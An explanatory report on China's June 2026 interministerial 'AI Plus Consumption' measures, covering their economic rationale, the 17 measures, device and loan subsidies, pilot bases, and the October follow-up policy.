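# China's 17 Measures to Promote AI in Consumer Goods and Services (June 2026)

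## What was announced, and why a commerce ministry promotes AI

On 18 June 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and seven other central bodies published 17 measures to spread artificial intelligence through consumer goods, services and shops. The measures make up a policy document, the "Implementation Opinions on Accelerating the Development of 'AI Plus Consumption'" (the "June document"). The Chinese text, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部等8部门关于加快“人工智能+消费”发展的实施意见* (2026), is dated 9 June.

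Many readers outside China probably learned of the measures from Reuters, whose reporters Lee and Bu relayed a summary by the state broadcaster CCTV. For goods, CCTV highlighted the aims of moving consumer electronics "from functional to intelligent" and developing a new market for humanoid robots. "From functional to intelligent" means roughly that a device should do more than its one fixed job, as when a pair of glasses also translates what a foreign speaker is saying. A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base, so the term excludes robot vacuum cleaners and the single mechanical arms on car assembly lines.

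CCTV gave humanoid robots rather more prominence than the ministries had. The heading in the Ministry of Commerce text refers to the consumption of AI robots in general. The eight bodies support research and development of humanoid robots, but the robots they name for the old and the young are elder-care and companion robots.

For services the argument was about labour. Lin Jian, deputy director of an institute under the commerce ministry, told CCTV's audience that high labour costs and uneven standards hold back spending on services, and that AI should loosen both limits. (Lin works for a body under the ministry that was launching the policy, so this is the official case and not an outside assessment.)

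### What kind of document it is

China's commerce ministry is known abroad mostly for trade disputes, but it also does a good deal of domestic work. According to *Mission*, its official list of duties, it plans urban and rural markets, guides the layout of shops, promotes chain stores, logistics and e-commerce, and monitors supply and demand for consumer goods. It is therefore responsible for addressing weak household spending.

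Other departments are mostly responsible for AI, and several of them also signed the measures. The co-signers are the Cyberspace Administration, which polices online content and data; the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planner; and the ministries of education, industry and information technology, civil affairs, housing, and culture and tourism. The Ministry of Finance did not sign, although the policy relies on subsidies. The eight bodies call for making good use of existing funding channels and name no new sum.

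"Opinions" sounds weaker in English than in Chinese, but an opinion still has much less force than a law. Chinese official documents come in fixed types. Communist Party rules from 1996, the General Office of the CPC Central Committee's *中国共产党机关公文处理条例*, defined an opinion as a document that sets out views on an important question and ways of handling it. The 2012 rules that replaced them, which CECC publishes in Chinese under the title *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, reserve a different type, the "order", for publishing regulations and announcing major compulsory measures. The word "implementation" in the title indicates that the signatories are carrying out a decision their superiors have already made.

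Papers like this are generally what Chinese lawyers call normative documents. Brookings' *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* explains that these often affect what people may do. Yet agencies have not had to use the more open procedure for binding regulations when issuing them. Since 2018 agencies have had to check that a normative document is lawful before adopting it, and a citizen who challenges an agency's action in court can ask the court to review a normative document the agency relied on.

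In practice, opinions are instructions down a hierarchy. The eight bodies close the June document by telling departments to coordinate and increase their support, and telling localities to experiment in ways that suit local conditions. The commerce ministry is to set up a working mechanism and press for results. The document sets no fines or deadlines, so a phone maker can ignore it without breaking the law, though a provincial commerce department has more reason to pay attention. *Guidelines on promoting the development of "AI + Consumption"* (2026), an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of government measures that affect trade, classifies the document as state aid and records no implementation date.

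### The two policies behind it

In their first sentence the eight bodies name two earlier policies that they are carrying out.

One is AI Plus, the programme of the State Council (China's cabinet) for spreading AI throughout the economy. The State Council released it in August 2025, and it is available in English as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. It also sets numerical targets, which the June document lacks. The "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents is to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

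In Chinese policy language, a smart terminal is a device through which people use AI, such as a phone, computer, watch or pair of glasses. The State Council's list also includes internet-connected cars, smart home devices and robots, so a humanoid robot also counts. An AI agent is software that carries out a multi-step task on a person's instruction. If someone tells a phone to get lunch for four people by noon, an agent finds a restaurant, fills the basket and pays, whereas an ordinary chatbot would only suggest places to eat.

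The sentence that sets the targets doesn't specify what the 70 percent is a share of. It could be people, households, companies or new devices sold, which would be quite different achievements. It is also unclear whether a phone with a single AI feature would count. The government could therefore easily declare the target met, and that claim would be hard to check.

Local governments have taken it up anyway. In western China, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), issued in December, sets targets of more than 70 percent by 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and more than 80 percent by 2027. Opinions without penalties tend to gain force this way, because local governments compete to be seen moving in the direction the centre has set. It is unclear whether Chongqing can measure its 70 percent any better than Beijing can.

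AI Plus also helps to explain why the commerce ministry is in the lead. In the same month, the industry ministry (MIIT) led a similar document for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which the commerce ministry co-signed. The State Council seems to be carrying out AI Plus sector by sector, through the ministry already responsible for each. On this reading, the June document is the part of AI Plus that covers consumption.

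The other parent policy is older and has much less to do with technology. In March 2025 the Chinese Communist Party and the State Council issued the *Special Action Plan to Boost Consumption*, which lists 30 actions to increase household spending. The first actions concern incomes, including wages and the minimum wage, returns on savings, farmers' earnings and the debts that local governments owe to companies. The next group covers childcare, schooling, health insurance and pensions. Number 15 is the trade-in programme, which subsidises households that replace or buy listed goods. "AI plus consumption" appears at number 19, alongside consumer drones, cruise routes and simpler registration for yachts. Beyond special treasury bonds for the trade-ins, the plan gives little detail on how the actions would be funded.

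The June document expands on one line of that plan and uses the subsidies from another. It does not change wages or pensions, which were the plan's first priorities.

### Weak spending and growing factories

The economic problem behind the measures is that China's industrial output has been growing faster than its retail sales. In 2025, retail sales grew 3.7 percent and industrial output grew 5.9 percent, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *National Economy Pushed Forward with Innovation-led and High-quality Development* (2026). The gap then widened. Retail sales grew 2.8 percent in January and February 2026 combined, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Total Retail Sales of Consumer Goods from January to February 2026* (2026). The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Total Retail Sales of Consumer Goods from January to April 2026* (2026)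 showed that growth had almost stopped by April. In May, sales fell 0.6 percent, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *National Economy Showed Steady Momentum with Innovation-led and High-quality Development in May* (2026).

| Period | Retail sales, change on a year earlier | Industrial output, change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | +3.7% | +5.9% |
| December 2025 | +0.9% | +5.2% |
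| April 2026 | +0.2% | +4.1% |
| May 2026 | −0.6% | +4.5% |
| January to May 2026 | +1.4% | +5.4% |

The May fall was the first monthly fall since December 2022. The published figure cannot have prompted the June document, because the bureau released it on 16 June, a week after the date on the document and two days before the document's publication. Officials could, however, already see the slide up to April.

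Factories have to export the goods that households do not buy, or sell them cheaply. In 2025 they did both, as exports rose 6.1 percent and producer prices, which manufacturers receive at the factory gate, fell 2.6 percent. Producer prices began to rise again in 2026, but exports continued to boom, rising 13.8 percent in May. Zhiwei Zhang, chief economist at Pinpoint Asset Management, warned in Daily Sabah's *China retail sales slump 1st time in years, investment also down* (2026) that export growth on this scale will probably lead to friction with trading partners. The bureau itself called the imbalance between strong supply and weak demand "acute".

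The retail figures are an imperfect measure of household spending. They cover goods and restaurant meals, including purchases by institutions, but leave out most services. Retail sales of services grew 5.4 percent in the first five months of 2026, and goods and services together grew 2.8 percent. In 2025, consumption per head rose 4.4 percent after inflation, slightly less than incomes.

Much of the weakness was in big purchases. In April, car sales fell 15.3 percent and household appliance sales 15.1 percent, while sales of telecommunication equipment, which includes phones, rose 6.2 percent. In May, car sales fell 16 percent, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, which puts cars at about a tenth of all retail sales. These figures suggest that sales of everything else still grew by around 1 percent, or close to zero after consumer price inflation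 of 1.2 percent. *China’s Retail Sales Slip 0.6% in May* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the statistics bureau blamed bad weather and a high base from the year before, and denied any broader deterioration. The high base is a fair explanation, since trade-in subsidies had lifted sales in 2025 and their effect was fading, though this is also a slight concern for anyone planning to use the same subsidies again.

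In a commentary published the same day as the measures, *商务部市场建设司负责人解读《关于加快“人工智能+消费”发展的实施意见》* (2026), an official of the commerce ministry's market development department said that AI creates new products and services, which in turn create new demand. This would be a good remedy for weak spending if households had money to spare but nothing they wanted to buy. Daily Sabah's reporting on the May figures points at least partly to other causes, slow income growth and insecure jobs, which were making people wary of borrowing to buy homes. It also mentions workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI, which complicates a policy that relies on AI to increase spending. A lack of appealing products and worries about income can both hold back spending, but if the worries about income matter more, AI glasses and smarter refrigerators will mainly draw money away from other purchases.

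A second reason for the policy is to help companies improve their AI products. Geopolitechs' *Selling AI to 1.4 Billion People* (2026) describes the June document as the demand-side companion to AI Plus, because large-scale use brings companies revenue, feedback and data that help them do this. That description somewhat oversimplifies AI Plus, in which the State Council had already made consumption one of six fields and set targets for adoption. The eight bodies make a similar argument, counting China's huge market and plentiful consumption data as advantages and saying they want consumer use to drive the next round of AI products. On this reasoning, translation glasses could be worth a subsidy even if they added nothing to total retail sales, because their maker would learn from the people wearing them. The idea is plausible, but Geopolitechs doesn't estimate how large the benefit is, and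 a maker would learn very little from a household robot that its owner rarely used.

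## What the 17 measures say

The eight bodies group their measures under five headings. The table condenses the full Chinese text from the Ministry of Commerce.

| Heading | No. | Subject | What the eight bodies want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 1 | New AI products | Faster launches of AI phones, computers and televisions; smart home goods; AI glasses; connected cars |
| | 2 | Robots | Research on humanoid robots; trials of care and companion robots |
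| | 3 | Launches | Debuts at trade fairs and the World AI Conference; brand stores; an "AI into homes" campaign |
| Services | 4 | Home services | Robot vacuum cleaners, smart refrigerators and kitchen equipment; smart homes in housing design |
| | 5 | Care for older people | A national information platform; nursing robots in care homes; home adaptations |
| | 6 | Culture and tourism | AI for trip planning, tickets and guiding; AI glasses at tourist sites; AI as an aid to artists |
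| | 7 | Hotels and restaurants | Service robots, self check-in, automated canteens and coffee machines |
| | 8 | Education | AI models for teaching; study assistants; teacher training |
| Commerce | 9 | Wholesale and retail | Smart equipment in older malls, shopping streets and food markets |
| | 10 | Online shopping | AI in customer service, design and marketing; digital presenters for live sales |
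| | 11 | Logistics | Smart warehouses; parcel lockers in remote areas; trials of driverless delivery |
| Promotion | 12 | Clusters | Districts and experience centres for AI products; rental, sharing and trial use |
| | 13 | Uses | A guide to AI uses; model cases; pilot bases; meetings between AI firms and shops |
| Environment | 14 | Money | Device purchase subsidy; local subsidies; loan interest subsidy; bank products; a state investment fund |
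| | 15 | Infrastructure | Roadside equipment and computing for connected cars and delivery vehicles |
| | 16 | Standards | Product standards, grades of intelligence, and interoperability (devices from different makers working together) |
| | 17 | Safety | Data and content security; consumer privacy; action on algorithms and fraud |

The word *changjing* recurs throughout the measures. Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics, translates it as "scenario". It means a concrete situation in which people use a product, such as paying at a shop till with smart glasses.

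In measures 5 to 11, the buyers of the technology are mostly organisations, although "consumption" suggests households. Care homes buy the nursing robots, hotels buy the check-in machines, and government offices, schools and hospitals buy the automated canteens. A hotel that buys a delivery robot is making an investment, which raises household spending only if guests then stay more often or pay more. Spending could rise if the robot lowers the hotel's labour costs and the hotel lowers its prices, but the hotel could also keep the saving.

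### How to read the verbs

Under measure 4, the ministries will "study" adding smart home equipment to the construction guide for "good housing", the government's term for better-built homes. The measure doesn't require the housing ministry to add it to the guide after the study.

The measures mostly use "encourage" for organisations that make their own decisions, such as online platforms that might open an AI section, banks that might design loans for AI products, and local governments that might add their own subsidies. "Guide" is somewhat stronger where a ministry supervises the organisation. The civil affairs ministry oversees care homes, so when it guides them to install nursing robots, their managers will probably take this more seriously than an online platform takes encouragement. The measures use "support" for both humanoid robot research and brand stores. The word implies that an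 agency will contribute something, perhaps a grant or a place at a trade fair, but the eight bodies don't specify what or how much.

The firmest commitments are the ones officials make about their own work. They will draw up a guide to AI uses in consumption, compile a list of settings that are open to AI companies, select model cases and write product standards. Anyone can check later whether the list exists. Measure 14 also tells departments to carry out the device purchase subsidy properly, which is firmer still, because that subsidy already has rules and money. (This ranking is a reading of who has to do what. The eight bodies do not define their verbs, and an ambitious mayor may treat "encourage" as an instruction.)

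The wording is more cautious about driverless delivery than about connected cars. Measure 11 calls for "prudent" development of driverless delivery, with low-speed vehicles and drones confined to places such as industrial parks, schools and mountain areas. In measure 1, the ministries want to "step up" support for connected cars, which exchange data with networks, other devices and road equipment. In measure 15, they want cities to build the roadside equipment moderately ahead of need.

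The June document has no budget, sales target or deadline. By contrast, the commerce ministry and other departments issued a retail guideline in July 2026 with aims for 2030, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate innovative development of retail industry* (2026). An earlier consumer goods plan, which Asia Times criticised, promised several multitrillion-yuan markets within three years. The June drafters may have thought the AI Plus targets were enough, and may also have had no money to attach to a new one.

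### Who signed, and who did not

Most signatories have at least one measure in their own field. The education ministry has measure 8, the culture and tourism ministry has measure 6, the civil affairs ministry has care homes in measure 5, and the housing ministry has the building guide in measure 4. The industry ministry handles devices and much of the standards work, the Cyberspace Administration handles data and content, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) approves the pilot bases in measure 13. The commerce ministry leads the group and covers shops.

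Like the finance ministry, the People's Bank of China (the central bank) did not sign, even though measure 14 relies partly on banks' willingness to lend. The State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices product quality, advertising and unfair trading, did not sign either, although measure 17 promises better action against consumer fraud.

The finance ministry's absence probably matters less than it seems, because the ministry had already committed money through other channels. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, lists them in its July 2026 report *“人工智能+消费”发展研究报告*. In September 2025 the finance and commerce ministries began paying pilot cities to try new forms of consumption. In December 2025 the finance ministry and the NDRC set the terms of the 2026 trade-in programme. The finance ministry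 has also extended a fund for service industries to 2028 and made spreading AI in consumption one of the fund's core purposes.

Shenzhen's rules for applicants show how one of these channels works. Under the city government's guide, *2026年中央资金深圳市消费新业态新模式新场景试点*, a company that builds a showcase for AI products can apply for central government money after completing it. The year's budget limits how many projects the city can fund, and applicants must accept any change the city makes to the amount. The company therefore risks getting less than it expected or nothing, so a cautious one will build only what it would have built without the funding.

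The market regulator's absence is harder to explain. Measure 17 is two sentences long. Geopolitechs also noticed how little space the document gives safety and attributed this to its purpose, since earlier AI policies had dealt with risk. That explanation is fair for content and data, but less so for ordinary consumer problems, such as a robot that breaks down. Guangming Daily's *“人工智能+消费”在城市商圈升温* (2026), a report from Beijing shops three months later, found no uniform rules for the quality, after-sales service, data privacy or advertising of AI products.

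### Humanoid robots on television and in the text

The word "humanoid" occurs once in the June document, where the ministries ask for research into robots that combine several senses and adapt to their surroundings. Since they are asking for research, the ministries presumably do not think such robots are on sale yet.

The consumer trials in measure 2 are for care and companion robots and AI "life assistants". The ministries want these products to become better at emotional companionship, health monitoring, help with moving and walking, and housework. They do not specify a body shape, so a lifting machine on wheels would qualify.

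CCTV's version, which Lee and Bu relayed, was bolder. A longer English news flash with very similar wording, GMT8 Press' *Bring AI into thousands of households* (2026), mentions a "new track for humanoid robot consumption" and robots moving from industrial to consumer settings. Neither idea is in measure 2. The ministries' preamble mentions "new tracks", but for AI industries in general. The phrase "from functional to intelligent" is also missing from the Chinese text, although it is a reasonable paraphrase of measure 1.

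Xu (2026), in *China plans to embed AI in consumer goods and services*, puts robots and AI life assistants at the centre of the push. That is easier to defend, because robots also appear as vacuum cleaners in measure 4, nursing aids in measure 5 and hotel staff in measure 7. Measure 14 lets local governments design their own subsidies within the trade-in framework, with priority for the smart terminals in AI Plus, which include robots. A city could therefore try to subsidise humanoid robots, although the central government has not told it to.

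### The case for selling early

CAICT and Geopolitechs both argue, as the ministries do, that early sales help companies to improve their products. Step by step, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A household buys a device, perhaps because a subsidy has lowered the price.
2. The maker earns revenue. If the device reports back, the maker also learns how people use it and where it fails.
3. Engineers use the money and the data to improve the product.
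4. The better product attracts more buyers, who bring in more money and data.

CAICT gives the example of smart door locks, which sometimes fail to recognise their owners' fingerprints. Records of those failures led engineers to write software that can match a partial print. CAICT also cites Tesla, whose cars collect and automatically label driving data that the company can use to train its self-driving software. Geopolitechs adds that a laboratory test cannot show which functions people value or will keep paying for.

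Each step can fail. The data may not address the product's main problem. A lock maker needs data on failed fingerprint scans, but more recordings of people ordering coffee won't help a maker of AI glasses whose main problem is a heavy battery. An improvement that engineers can measure may also be too small for buyers to notice.

CAICT itself raises a further difficulty, apparently without meaning to. Some flagship phones can now run models with more than ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), so they can process images and speech without sending them to a data centre. CAICT welcomes this because sensitive data, such as purchasing habits and biometric records, can stay on the user's device. But step 2 of the argument depends on data reaching the maker, and data that stays on the device does not.

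There are partial ways round this. CAICT recommends federated learning, in which each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. Makers can also ask users to share error reports. Both methods give engineers less information. For example, an engineer who receives only a model update cannot listen to the sentence that the glasses mistranslated. This matters less for cars, which can send back recordings of roads without revealing much about their owners' private lives, than for companion robots, whose most useful data would be their owners' conversations. The argument from data therefore looks strongest for connected cars and weakest for some of the products in measure 2.

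CAICT also reports, in a passage on model compression and specialised chips, that the cost of running AI models, per fragment of text, fell by more than 90 percent between 2025 and the first half of 2026. Much of what makes AI devices better and cheaper therefore seems to come from model developers and chip designers, and would have come without the measures.

A second version of the argument depends on sales volume and needs no data. If a company spends 100 million yuan developing a pair of glasses, it must recover 1,000 yuan of that cost from each pair if it sells 100,000, but only 100 yuan if it sells a million. Larger sales therefore allow lower prices, which increase sales further. Geopolitechs points out that China has used similar tools, including subsidies, cheap finance and state investment, for electric cars and renewable energy equipment. It also expects a benefit from standards,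 because companies with a large home market are better placed to shape the technical rules that others follow. Foreign companies have some reason to watch these standards. USITO's *MOFCOM and Seven Other Ministries Release Implementation Opinions*, a notice from an office that represents American technology firms in China, identifies the standards for AI devices and interoperability as priorities.

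### Are consumers being asked to clear the warehouse?

Tan (2026), in *China bets on local consumers to power its AI ambitions*, offers a less flattering explanation, which is that Beijing's own industrial strategy has left Chinese factories making more than they can sell, and the government hopes households will buy the surplus. Asia Times made a similar objection to the earlier consumer goods plan, saying the government was trying to change what households buy rather than how much they earn.

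The wording of the June document gives this reading some support. Although the policy is about consumption, the title of Measure 1 is about increasing the *supply* of AI products. The gap between industrial output and retail sales is also consistent with this reading.

Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, in effect replied to this in an interview with the state-run Global Times (Qi, 2026, *China rolls out tech-driven commerce plan to push AI-powered manufacturing*). He said that larger demand spreads the upfront cost of research and so helps new technologies break even, which is the same argument made about the glasses. It works well for those of the 17 measures' products that few people own yet and whose makers are still paying for development. But the measures also cover refrigerators and ordinary phones, whose makers reached large scale long ago. The argument works badly for these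 products, and subsidizing them looks much more like helping to clear stock.

Another reply is that the June document was never meant to deal with incomes. On 13 July China published its first five-year plan devoted entirely to consumption, which Tan says includes higher incomes and stronger social safety nets. That weakens the charge that Beijing ignores incomes altogether, though the plan itself does not raise anyone's income this year.

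Both explanations can be true of the same sale, since selling a pair of glasses clears stock and also brings in money for the next model. But if early sales improve the products, people should keep using them and sales should hold up after the subsidies end, whereas if the policy mainly clears stock, sales should drop.

### Clusters, experience centres and pilot bases

Few people will spend a month's wages on a device they have never tried, so Measure 12 is meant to make AI products easier to try. The ministries want selected cities to set up "clusters" (districts where AI shops, demonstrations and services are close together) and build experience centres where visitors can test the products. They also encourage rental, sharing and trial use in malls, museums, tourist sites and care homes. Rental particularly suits expensive products that people might need only briefly, such as a robot for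 a family party.

On 8 May, a month before the date on the ministries' document, the Xuhui district government and Shanghai's commerce commission (2026) issued measures for a "technology consumption" zone, including plans for space on the Xuhui riverfront where young companies could display, launch and sell new products. In August, the Yizhuang area of Beijing added a 9,600-square-metre robot shopping district with more than 50 devices for education, elder care and the home, according to *AI中国｜消费“新地图”持续上新 八大场景解锁多元体验* (2026), a feature from China National Radio's website, 央广网. Businesses there offer rental and custom services as well as sales.

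Nanjing has an experience centre like those the ministries describe, with 15 themed areas and more than 200 devices. *探访南京AI智能体集散中心* (2026), a photo report from the state news agency 新华社, shows visitors in October playing chess against a robot, exercising with an AI trainer and trying on AI glasses. None of these accounts includes sales figures, so they show that people visit but not whether they buy. Guangming Daily's reporter heard many shoppers ask for a robot that could clean the house, and concluded that most AI products on sale were fun but not much use in daily life.

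Measure 13 is aimed at an earlier stage and concerns pilot bases, where companies turn a laboratory prototype into something a factory can make or a business can run. For AI, a base usually provides shared computing power, data, models and a realistic place to test. On 17 July, a month after the document came out, the appliance maker Haier announced that it would build the first national AI pilot base for household goods and appliances. The commerce ministry recommended the base and the NDRC approved it, according to IT之家's technology news report *全国首个，海尔承建家居家电方向国家人工智能应用中试基地* (2026). Haier will lead the base together with industry bodies, universities and other companies, and says it will help smaller firms catch up. Smaller firms may still hesitate to test unreleased products at a base run by their largest competitor.

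*打通AI走向文旅市场“关口”，全国首个文旅方向国家级中试基地落地浙江* (2026), a local news report by 潮新闻, describes a base for culture and tourism that opened in Hangzhou on 28 September. The site covers 143,000 square metres. By the opening, 24 companies had registered there and 18 had moved in, with about a hundred more in talks. One of the base's models inspects old buildings. A worker uploads a photograph with a one-sentence description, and the model identifies more than ten types of damage with over 87 percent accuracy. This could help a small town that has a temple but no conservation expert of its own, provided that an outside expert reviews the serious cases. The operators plan 33 trial uses and 15 industry standards over the next three years.

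Hangzhou's base has little to do with shopping, but Shenzhen and Dongguan share a base for phones and other mobile devices. CAICT says the shared base has links with more than 140 companies, which is a much looser measure than the number of tenants or finished products.

In *抓好AI应用中试基地建设*, a commentary for the state-run Economic Daily, 徐 and 潘 (2026) complained of bases with overlapping purposes, weak management and no clear way to earn money. They blamed poor links with industry and too little attention to what customers need, and advised places with few suitable companies to use a neighbour's base before building a full one of their own. Local governments often copy whatever Beijing has just praised, which could create excess capacity in the facilities meant to help AI products find a market.

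### The October measures

On 19 October 2026 the commerce ministry and eight co-signers issued 18 more measures under the slogan of using technology to invigorate commerce. The Chinese text, the Ministry of Commerce's *商务部等9部门关于加快推进科技兴商的意见* (2026), covers many of the same areas as the 17 measures, including smart phones, computers, wearables, home devices, robots, care for older people, restaurants, tourism, smart warehouses and driverless delivery.

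Such repetition is normal. CAICT counts ten policy documents on AI and consumption between March 2025 and June 2026, and in one of them, from September 2025, the commerce ministry had already called for a larger supply of AI devices. The differences are more informative:

| Subject | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories found in only one document | Civil affairs; housing | Science and technology; central bank; market regulator |
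| Robots | Research on humanoid robots; trials of care and companion robots | "Embodied intelligence" in household services and logistics |
| AI agents | One sentence of general support | Agents for shopping advice, shop management and logistics, with graded rules |
| Grading of AI devices | Create a standard | Apply the national standard |
| Consumer data | General protection | Limits on collection, use and sharing; possibly a list of forbidden uses |
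| Money | Existing channels, with named subsidies | Existing channels, with no named subsidies |

Embodied intelligence is the Chinese policy term for AI that controls a physical body, such as a humanoid robot. In October the ministries wanted it to reach household services, which is closer than measure 2 to what CCTV had reported in June. They also focused more on how goods are made and distributed, and wanted factories that produce to order, AI customisation, greener packaging, a better second-hand trade and more after-sales service for smart products in rural counties.

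The finance ministry was absent again, but officials did mention subsidies at the press conference. Wei Wei of the industry ministry said it would use trade-ins to spread AI phones and computers, according to 祝 (2026), *9部门首提“科技兴商” ，18条举措重塑商贸全链条*, in the business newspaper Yicai. Yuan Xiaoming, an assistant minister at the Ministry of Commerce, said people could verify the new measures' results. That overstates what the measures offer, because they again include no budget, target or deadline.

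Policymakers had plenty of reasons to try again. Retail sales grew 1.1 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out measures to spur consumption through tech innovation* (2026), compared with 1.4 percent in the first five. Four months is too short to judge the June measures, especially as most of them were still plans.

The market regulator's signature may be the most practical addition. The October text calls for tighter online checks on the compulsory certification that China requires before many kinds of electrical goods can be sold, and for trials of a QR code that lets buyers trace a certificate. Those checks pose a greater risk to traders who list uncertified appliances than anything in the June document.

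## Subsidies for phones, computers and smart glasses

Measure 14, on funding, is the part of the June document shoppers are most likely to notice. In it, the eight bodies point to four sources of state money that all existed before June 2026.

| Source | In place since | What a buyer gets | What the eight bodies added in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device purchase subsidy | 2025 (glasses: January 2026) | 15% off, up to 500 yuan | A reminder to carry it out properly |
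| Local subsidies within the trade-in programme | Early 2026 | Often 15% off, up to 1,500 yuan | Encouragement to favour AI devices |
| Loan interest subsidy | September 2025 | One percentage point off the interest rate | Encouragement to use it for AI products |
| National AI investment fund | January 2025 | Nothing directly | A call to support AI in consumption |

### From the treasury to the shop

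The trade-in programme is the largest of the four. The government funds it mainly with ultra-long special treasury bonds, which run for decades and raise money for specific purposes. According to the news site 环球网, the programme had 150 billion yuan of bond money in 2024 and 300 billion in 2025. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports 250 billion for 2026, so funding fell by a sixth in the year the ministries wanted the programme to give AI more support. The money also has to cover cars and large appliances.

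The device purchase subsidy covers phones, tablets, smart watches and wristbands, and smart glasses, which joined the national list in January 2026. The state pays 15 percent of the price, up to 500 yuan, on devices that cost no more than 6,000 yuan. Each person can claim for one item of each type. 上海市人民政府 (the Shanghai city government) and Shanxi province give the same figures in their local rules, and the state newspaper 科技日报 (2026) confirms that the rate is the same nationwide. Buyers do not have to hand in an old phone, even though the subsidy is part of a "trade-in" programme.

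Computers count as appliances. The subsidy rate is also 15 percent, but the cap is 1,500 yuan, according to the Shanghai government's English-language *China unveils 2026 subsidy scheme for home appliance trade-ins* (2025). Only computers with the top energy efficiency grade qualify. SMM, a market data firm, reports that in 2025 the rate for that grade was 20 percent and the cap was 2,000 yuan. The subsidy on a qualifying 8,000-yuan computer therefore fell from 1,600 yuan in 2025 to 1,200 yuan in 2026.

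Eligibility under these rules depends on a product's type, price and, for computers, energy use, but not on what its AI can do. A buyer saves 300 yuan on a basic 2,000-yuan phone but nothing on a 7,000-yuan flagship that runs a large AI model offline.

Shops take the discount off at the till, after some checks. In Shanxi, the shop first uploads the device's serial number to a provincial platform, then activates the device on the spot and photographs the box and the screen. The province wants to stop shops from claiming for sales that never happened. Shops cover the discount until the government repays them, which gives small shops that cannot wait for the money some reason to stay out of the scheme. In one such repayment in 2026, Shanghai's Development and Reform Commission assigned 149 million yuan of bond money to 377 companies for devices they had already discounted. The discount is at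 most 500 yuan per device, so the money covered at least 298,000 devices.

### What the provinces have added

The national rules for 2026 also let local governments subsidise smart home products, including ones designed for older people, and choose the categories and rates themselves. On 3 June, two weeks before the eight bodies published their measures, Yicai reported that Anhui province was offering 15 percent off cleaning robots, exoskeletons (wearable frames that help with walking or lifting), smart toilets, smart locks and dishwashers.

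Jiangsu had moved even earlier. 环球网's *每人最高1.5万元,江苏以旧换新“省补”苏宁易购开补* (2026) lists ten products there that qualify for 15 percent off, up to 1,500 yuan each. One group, called "AI plus" smart terminals, includes robot vacuum cleaners, digital cameras and robots with embodied intelligence. Measure 14 thus calls for other provinces to do roughly what Jiangsu was already doing. Digital cameras fit oddly in this group, which suggests that a province can stretch the AI label to suit what its factories make or its shops sell. According to 环球网, the choice of products took local industry into account.

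Adding product categories does not add funding. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu Rolls Out Enhanced Subsidies for Locally Determined Categories* (2026) presents the policy as a way to make good use of the same treasury bonds. Budgets can be tight. Chongqing's commerce commission began subsidising robot cleaners, smart toilets, hearing aids, walking aids and home oxygen machines on 8 May, with 90 million yuan for May and June together. At the full subsidy of 1,500 yuan per item, that covers 60,000 purchases in one of China's largest cities. Buyers must first obtain a coupon, and the offer ends when the money runs out.

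### What a buyer saves, with and without a loan

Under the loan interest subsidy, the state pays one percentage point of the annual interest on a personal consumer loan (Caixin Global, *China Expands Consumer Loan Subsidies to Boost Spending*, 2026). A borrower whose bank charges 3 percent therefore pays 2 percent. Under a January 2026 notice from the finance ministry, the central bank and the financial regulator, credit card instalments also qualify, and a borrower can receive up to 3,000 yuan a year from each lender. The notice also removed limits on what people could buy with larger loans.

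Well before June, the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China listed phones, tablets, computers and wearable devices in its subsidy agreement with borrowers, so AI products already qualified.

The example below uses the official subsidy terms and made-up prices of 5,000 yuan for a phone and 2,000 yuan for a pair of AI glasses. The 3 percent interest rate is the lowest that a Beijing branch of China Construction Bank was offering when the China Securities Journal visited in August 2025. The buyer borrows the whole discounted price for a year and repays it in a single payment.

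| | Phone | AI glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Shop price | 5,000 yuan | 2,000 yuan |
| Device purchase subsidy | 500 (the cap; 15% would be 750) | 300 |
| Cost if the buyer pays at once | 4,500 | 1,700 |
| Interest for one year at 3% | 135 | 51 |
| Part of the interest the state pays | 45 | 17 |
| Total cost with the subsidised loan | 4,590 | 1,734 |

The device purchase subsidy cuts the price of the phone by 10 percent and the glasses by 15 percent. The loan interest subsidy is much smaller. It is worth 45 yuan on the phone, or about 24 yuan if the buyer repays in monthly instalments, because the debt shrinks over the year. A buyer who can pay in cash is still better off not borrowing, unless the shop offers interest-free credit.

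A borrower would need to owe 300,000 yuan for a year to receive the full 3,000-yuan loan subsidy, so the policy makes more sense for cars and home renovation than for the pocket-sized devices in measure 1. But it has no price ceiling, which helps buyers of expensive phones. A 6,500-yuan phone gets nothing from the device purchase subsidy but up to 65 yuan from the loan subsidy.

According to Global Trade Alert, the national AI investment fund launched in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. It invests in companies rather than subsidizing purchases, so shoppers benefit only if one of those companies later makes something better or cheaper.

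### How many AI glasses people buy

On the day of the October measures, the commerce ministry said that sales of smart glasses on major platforms had risen 110 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua. The ministry did not give the number of units sold, which is small.

The research firm IDC put shipments of smart glasses in China at 611,000 units in the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to 金融界's *IDC报告：2026年第二季度全球智能眼镜增长35.3%* (2026). This was China's first decline, and TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) reported it as one. Yicai Global's *Chinese Shipments of AI, XR Glasses Surge, Boosting Supply Chain Growth* (2026), which used the same IDC data, reported a surge.

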